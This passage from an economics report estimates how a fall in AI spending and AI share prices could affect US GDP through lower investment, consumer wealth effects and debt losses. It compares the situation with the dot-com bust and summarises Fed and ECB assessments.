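Accounting rules strengthen the effect. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips that cost $40 billion to make and last five years. It buys no more after that, and no customer ever pays to use the chips. The chip maker records its whole profit on delivery, while the cloud company spreads the cost over five years.

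| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's profit | +$60 billion | 0 | +$60 billion |
| Cloud company's cost | −$20 billion | −$20 billion | −$100 billion |
| **Combined profit** | **+$40 billion** | **−$20 billion** | **−$40 billion** |

Over five years the two companies lose $40 billion, the cost of making chips that nobody needed. But in the first year their combined profit rises by $40 billion. If investors value shares at 25 times annual profit, that rise adds $1 trillion to the stock market, and the gain disappears when the orders stop.

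The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September attributes the entire rise in US share prices in 2026 up to that point to strong actual and expected profits. Prices fell relative to profits, which is healthier than a boom in which prices run far ahead of them. However, some of today's profits come from AI spending and would fall with it. Prices also remain high relative to profits by historical standards, according to Yicai's summary of the Fed's November *Financial Stability Report*, *美联储重磅报告* (2026).

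Several things could start a reversal. According to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the ECB thinks investors could lose confidence if news about AI adoption disappoints them. It also thinks worries about financing or competition from cheaper models could threaten AI companies' profits. Politics could slow data center construction even if demand stays strong. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*, reports that measures restricting data centers passed in 44 places in the November elections.

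### A few companies dominate the stock market

A fall in AI companies' share prices would affect many people who never chose to invest in AI, because their pensions are invested in index funds. In October 2025 the Bank of England noted that the five largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, made up close to 30 percent of its value, more than at any time in 50 years. If those five companies lost 40 percent of their value, the index would fall by about 12 percent even if every other share kept its price.

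The ECB's November 2026 review describes "extreme market concentration in U.S. technology and AI-related firms" (quoted in Xinhua, *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics*, 2026). Concentration makes an abrupt fall more likely because the same news, such as a weak forecast from one big customer, can affect several of the largest companies at once. European investors also own bonds issued by American technology companies, which have begun to borrow in euros to pay for data centers.

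### Lower investment

Furman estimates that US investment in data centers, computers and communications equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. If it returned to its old trend within a year, investment would fall by 1.3 percent of GDP. Imports would also fall, by about 1 percent of GDP, so American production would fall by only 0.3 percent, or about $100 billion. Li puts normal US growth at about 2 percent a year, so the economy would still grow.

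Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, calculated in November that AI investment accounted for roughly 65 percent of US growth over three quarters, but that figure does not subtract imports.

The effect on US production would depend on what companies cut. About 90 percent of the value of construction is domestic, compared with about 10 percent for computers. A $100 billion cut in data center construction would therefore reduce US production by about $90 billion, and the same cut in servers would reduce it by about $10 billion. Companies that had already ordered their chips might cut construction first, which would shift more of the loss to the United States.

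The rest would fall on the countries that make the equipment, especially Taiwan and South Korea. Fed staff noted in September that demand for AI hardware was helping manufacturing abroad grow at a solid pace. A cut in US AI spending could therefore seriously damage those countries' economies even if it barely slowed the American one.

A fall in AI spending would also bring some relief to the rest of the US economy. According to the September minutes, market commentators thought heavy borrowing for AI had helped push up interest rates on US government bonds. Less borrowing should lower those rates, which would help housing and other construction. But builders need time to plan new projects, so the help would probably arrive after the layoffs at data center sites.

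### Lower consumer spending

A fall in share prices could do more damage, because Americans own so many shares. Households held roughly $60 trillion of them in late 2025, including those in mutual funds and pensions. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) estimates that people spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose.

If all share prices fell by 20 percent, households would lose $12 trillion and cut their spending by about $360 billion a year. If a tenth of the lost spending would have been on imports, US production would fall by about $325 billion, or 1 percent of GDP. That is three times the loss from investment returning to its trend.

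The calculation probably overstates the loss in the first year, because people adjust their spending gradually and may ignore a fall they expect to be brief. Most shares also belong to wealthy households, which can draw on savings. Furman's model gives a smaller effect for the boom so far: extra spending by shareholders has added about 0.3 percent to GDP. A fall in share prices that only reversed the boom's gains would lower GDP by about the same amount.

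Wealthy households account for a large share of consumer spending. If a fall in share prices led them to postpone holidays, car purchases and home repairs, much of the loss would fall on people who work in hotels, car dealerships and construction and who own few shares.

### Losses on bonds, loans and leases

Debt is the newest part of the boom and the hardest to measure. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to the Fed's *Financial Stability Report*. This borrowing made up about 31 percent of the bonds issued by financially strong companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. The outstanding amount of this debt in public markets exceeded $1.1 trillion. Private loans would add to that, but nobody outside the deals knows by how much.

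The Fed also estimates that large technology companies have committed around $3 trillion to future leases, contracts and guarantees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that these commitments have grown faster than the seven companies' debt. The commitments can be as hard to escape as debt, although they don't count as debt on the companies' balance sheets. A company that has agreed to rent a data center for 15 years owes the rent even if it no longer needs the building.

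These obligations protect the landlord and its lenders as long as the tenant can pay. They offer much less protection if the tenant is an AI lab or a small cloud company with little profit. If that tenant can't pay, the lender may have to sell the chips, whose price would be falling because other lenders were selling too.

Chip makers often reduce that risk for the lender by guaranteeing what used chips will be worth. Suppose a chip maker guarantees that chips bought new for $100 million will sell for at least $50 million after three years. If they sell for only $20 million, the chip maker must pay the lender the other $30 million. This makes the loan safer but moves the loss to the chip maker at a time when its own sales are probably falling. Yicai reports that the Fed concluded that, because of such arrangements, large technology companies could lose far more in a downturn than their balance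 sheets suggest.

If borrowers default on 10 percent of the $1.1 trillion of public debt and lenders recover 40 percent of the defaulted amount, lenders lose $66 billion. If they then cut lending by $2 for every dollar lost, other borrowers have $132 billion less to spend. Subtracting 15 percent for imports leaves a fall in GDP of about $112 billion, or 0.3 percent. The $2 figure is a guess, and it matters more than any other number in the calculation. Lenders with plenty of capital might hardly cut back, while frightened ones might refuse nearly all new borrowers.

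Banks' exposure to AI looks manageable if losses stay moderate. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private lenders and utilities involved in AI projects, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). A 10 percent loss would be about $100 billion, or roughly four and a half months of the US banking industry's 2024 profits. Many of these borrowers, such as utilities and the biggest technology companies, are unlikely to default.

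### Adding up the losses

The table compares a moderate fall with a severe one. In the severe case, AI investment falls by 2 percent of GDP, share prices halve, and borrowers default on a quarter of the debt. The other assumptions are the same in both cases.

| Loss of US GDP | Moderate fall | Severe fall |
|---|---|---|
| Lower investment | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Lower consumer spending | 1.0% | 2.4% |
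| Losses on debt | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| **Total** | **1.6%** | **3.7%** |

If normal growth is about 2 percent a year, the moderate fall would leave the economy barely growing, and further bad news could start a recession. The severe fall would cause a recession even if the losses were spread over 18 months. Falling share prices account for most of the damage in both cases, so data center spending is a poor guide to how much the economy could lose.

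The table leaves out two large effects that work in opposite directions. People who lose their jobs spend less, which leads to further job losses. But central banks and governments usually respond to a downturn with lower interest rates, tax cuts or extra spending.

Published scenarios fall in a similar range. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter lending, would reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points. Gita Gopinath, a former senior official at the fund, calculated the effects of a much larger shock in *The Economist* in October 2025. A crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion and reduce US GDP growth by about 2 percentage points, before counting any fall in investment. She assumed that households would cut spending by about 3.5 cents for each dollar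 lost, close to the 3 cents above.

### What central banks think

According to *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026), the ECB's main concern is that a fall in technology shares could spread beyond shareholders to bond markets and investment funds, because companies now borrow so much to build data centers. The ECB does not think euro area banks have large direct investments in AI. But the banks lend to and trade with funds, insurers and other financial companies that do, so losses could reach them indirectly. The ECB also finds AI financing hard to follow, because AI companies fund and buy from one another.

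Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports that the ECB also sees the recent wave of very large share offerings as a possible sign of excessive optimism late in a boom. Companies prefer to sell shares when they think the price is high, so a rush of offerings can be a warning that shares are overpriced. The warning is imprecise because fast-growing companies also need to raise money when their shares are fairly priced.

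Fed officials discussed similar risks at their October meeting, although they focused mainly on inflation. According to the minutes, published on November 18, almost all mentioned the risk that returns on AI investment would disappoint investors. CFi.CN's *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026) adds that most pointed to the rapid growth of AI debt and its complex, opaque structure, while a few worried that the risks were increasingly concentrated in a handful of companies. Fed staff warned that off-balance-sheet leases and circular financing could increase losses.

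The minutes are less alarming about the financial system as a whole. The system might amplify a shock slightly more than before, mainly because share prices are high and hedge funds have borrowed heavily, according to the minutes as reported in East Money's *比加息更关键的纪要细节* (2026). Strong banks and households with moderate debts would absorb some of the damage.

In the Fed's autumn survey of market participants and other outside contacts, 87 percent named AI as an important risk to US financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months, up from 50 percent in the spring (The Paper's *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (2026)). Their answers covered cyberattacks that use AI as well as high share prices and complicated loans, so the 87 percent figure is not the share who expect a crash.

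The Bank of England had reached much the same view in December 2025. It cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. It warned that, with so much debt, a fall in share prices could cause losses on loans as well. Borrowing has since surged, closely following those estimates.

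At a private gathering of investors in October 2026, however, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom threatens the financial system (Hedgeweek's *Bessent dismisses systemic AI risks at private hedge fund investor gathering* (2026)). The size of the debt partly supports his view. AI debt in public markets equals about 3 percent of US GDP, whereas Americans' home mortgages equaled more than 70 percent before the 2008 crisis. Counting all of the $3 trillion in leases, contracts and guarantees as debt would raise the AI total to about 12 percent.

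Whether losses become a crisis also depends on how much investors have borrowed. Suppose a hedge fund has $10 million of its own and borrows $40 million to buy $50 million of shares. A 10 percent fall costs it $5 million, half of its own money. Its lenders may then demand repayment, forcing it to sell shares, which pushes prices down for other funds in the same position. Hedge funds' borrowing is at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, and a small number of funds account for much of it.

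### The dot-com bust

The closest precedent is the boom in internet and telecom companies that ended in 2000. The Nasdaq share index, which contains many technology companies, fell by 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. The recession that followed lasted from March to November 2001 and was mild by historical standards. US GDP still grew by about 1 percent in 2001, but unemployment rose from 4.3 to 6.3 percent and did not peak until mid-2003.

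The collapse did not cause a general banking crisis. Many of the losses fell on shareholders, who could not demand their money back, and on holders of telecom bonds. The Fed cut its interest rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent during 2001. Lower rates helped keep house prices rising, which offset part of households' losses on shares, and consumer spending continued to grow.

| | Telecom boom | AI boom |
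|---|---|---|
| Typical heavy borrowers | New network companies with little or no profit | Very profitable technology companies, along with smaller cloud companies and developers |
| Main asset | Fiber-optic cable | Chips and servers |
| Useful life of the asset | Decades | About five or six years |
| Fed's interest rate | 6.5% at the end of 2000 | 3.75–4% in November 2026 |
| Inflation | About 2.5% in 2000 | 3.8% in August 2026 |

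The borrowers are much stronger this time. Companies such as Global Crossing, which built an international fiber network, depended on new loans and share sales because their revenue didn't cover their costs. By contrast, financially strong technology companies have issued most of the AI debt, and most of them could repay it with revenue from advertising, software and online shopping even if their AI products failed.

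The assets bought with AI spending are weaker than the fiber-optic cable laid during the telecom boom. When the cable company Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, it listed assets of $22.4 billion. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5 percent of the reorganized business for $250 million, which valued all its shares at about $400 million. The original investors lost nearly everything, but the cable still worked. New owners could carry more data on it by replacing the equipment at each end, and much of the fiber from those years was still in use two decades later.

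Chips would lose much more of their useful life than fiber cable if demand took that long to recover. If a cable lasts 25 years and a chip lasts five, four idle years use up 16 percent of the cable's life and 80 percent of the chip's. This comparison slightly overstates the loss for chips, since an idle chip wears out less and an old one can still handle simple questions when newer models need better hardware. Data center buildings and power connections also last for decades. But much of the money goes into equipment that will soon be obsolete, so lenders who repossess it will need to sell quickly.

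The telecom bust suggests that a market can fall very far without a deep recession. It is less reassuring about the next bust, because inflation was low in 2001 and the Fed could cut interest rates freely.

### What would soften a fall

The strongest protection against a financial crisis is the cash that the largest companies earn. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together still had cash left over during the past 12 months, and halving their planned spending for 2026 would save them about $365 billion a year. They can therefore stop most of their borrowing by building less. That would protect their lenders but hurt their suppliers, who would lose the revenue. Investment could fall sharply even while the largest borrowers remained safe.

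Long contracts would also slow the decline. Companies can't immediately cancel trillions of dollars of leases and orders, so construction would probably taper off over several quarters. That would give suppliers time to find other work. But companies would keep paying for capacity they didn't need, and the weakest might run out of money.

Demand from customers limits how far AI spending could fall. Customers already pay OpenAI and Anthropic tens of billions of dollars a year, and most would still want the product after a stock market crash, except startups that pay for it with investors' money.

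### What would make it worse

High inflation could delay help from the Fed. Prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to August 2026, well above the Fed's 2 percent target, and almost all officials at its October meeting thought further interest rate increases would probably be appropriate. Traders expect one at the December 8–9 meeting. In a crash, officials would have to choose between supporting the economy and bringing down inflation.

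They might not face that choice for long. The AI boom is raising the prices of chips and electronics, so a bust would remove some of the upward pressure on prices. The Fed could also cut rates by nearly 4 percentage points before reaching zero, not much less than it cut them in 2001. But a bust would do little about high energy prices, which most officials see as a major cause of the current inflation.

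Raising rates could also hurt the rest of the economy more than the companies behind the boom. Paul Donovan, an economist at the bank UBS, thinks demand for AI is largely beyond the Fed's reach. He thinks that to offset it, the Fed would have to create nearly recessionary conditions in the parts of the economy that respond to interest rates, such as housing and small businesses. AI spending would then be supporting a weaker economy, and a sudden fall in that spending would do more harm. Still, investors have become more selective. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), chairman Kevin Warsh notes that borrowing had become harder for some businesses since the September rate increase. The big cloud companies already pay unusually high interest compared with the government, mainly because they are issuing so many long-term bonds.

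The other serious danger is lenders that regulators can't easily observe. *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports concerns at the Fed that existing data miss banks' indirect exposure to AI. For example, a bank may lend to a private credit fund, which lends to a developer, which builds a data center for an AI lab. The bank's records show only a loan to the fund, so several banks could be exposed to the same lab without knowing it.

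Private credit funds are also under some strain already. According to Yicai's summary of the Fed report, business development companies, which lend to medium-sized firms, have fallen in price and continue to limit how much investors can withdraw. These limits prevent a rush to sell loans at low prices, but investors who can't withdraw from one fund may sell other assets instead, which can spread the pressure to markets unrelated to AI.

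### Why productivity could keep rising after a crash

Investors can lose money on a technology even if it raises productivity across the economy. US productivity grew by an average of 3.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2004, a period that includes the whole dot-com bust. Many of the companies that had built telecom networks went bankrupt, but businesses kept the computers and software they had bought and kept finding better ways to use them.

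A fall in the price of AI could hurt investors without making workers less productive. The accounting firm in this report's first example pays $200,000 a year for an AI subscription that lets it do the same work in fewer hours. If competition from cheaper models halved the price, the firm would save $100,000 a year and the AI company would lose that much revenue. The accountants would be as productive as before, and other firms that had found the subscription too expensive might buy it. But shareholders and lenders who had counted on the old price could suffer severe losses.

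A crash would still slow some of the productivity gains from LLMs. Labs would have less money to train new models, and businesses in a recession tend to cut staff training and reorganization, which seem to be needed before LLMs raise productivity. Cheap computing left over from the boom would last only a few years, unlike the fiber left from the dot-com boom. But existing models would keep working, and businesses would keep the software and skills they had built around them.
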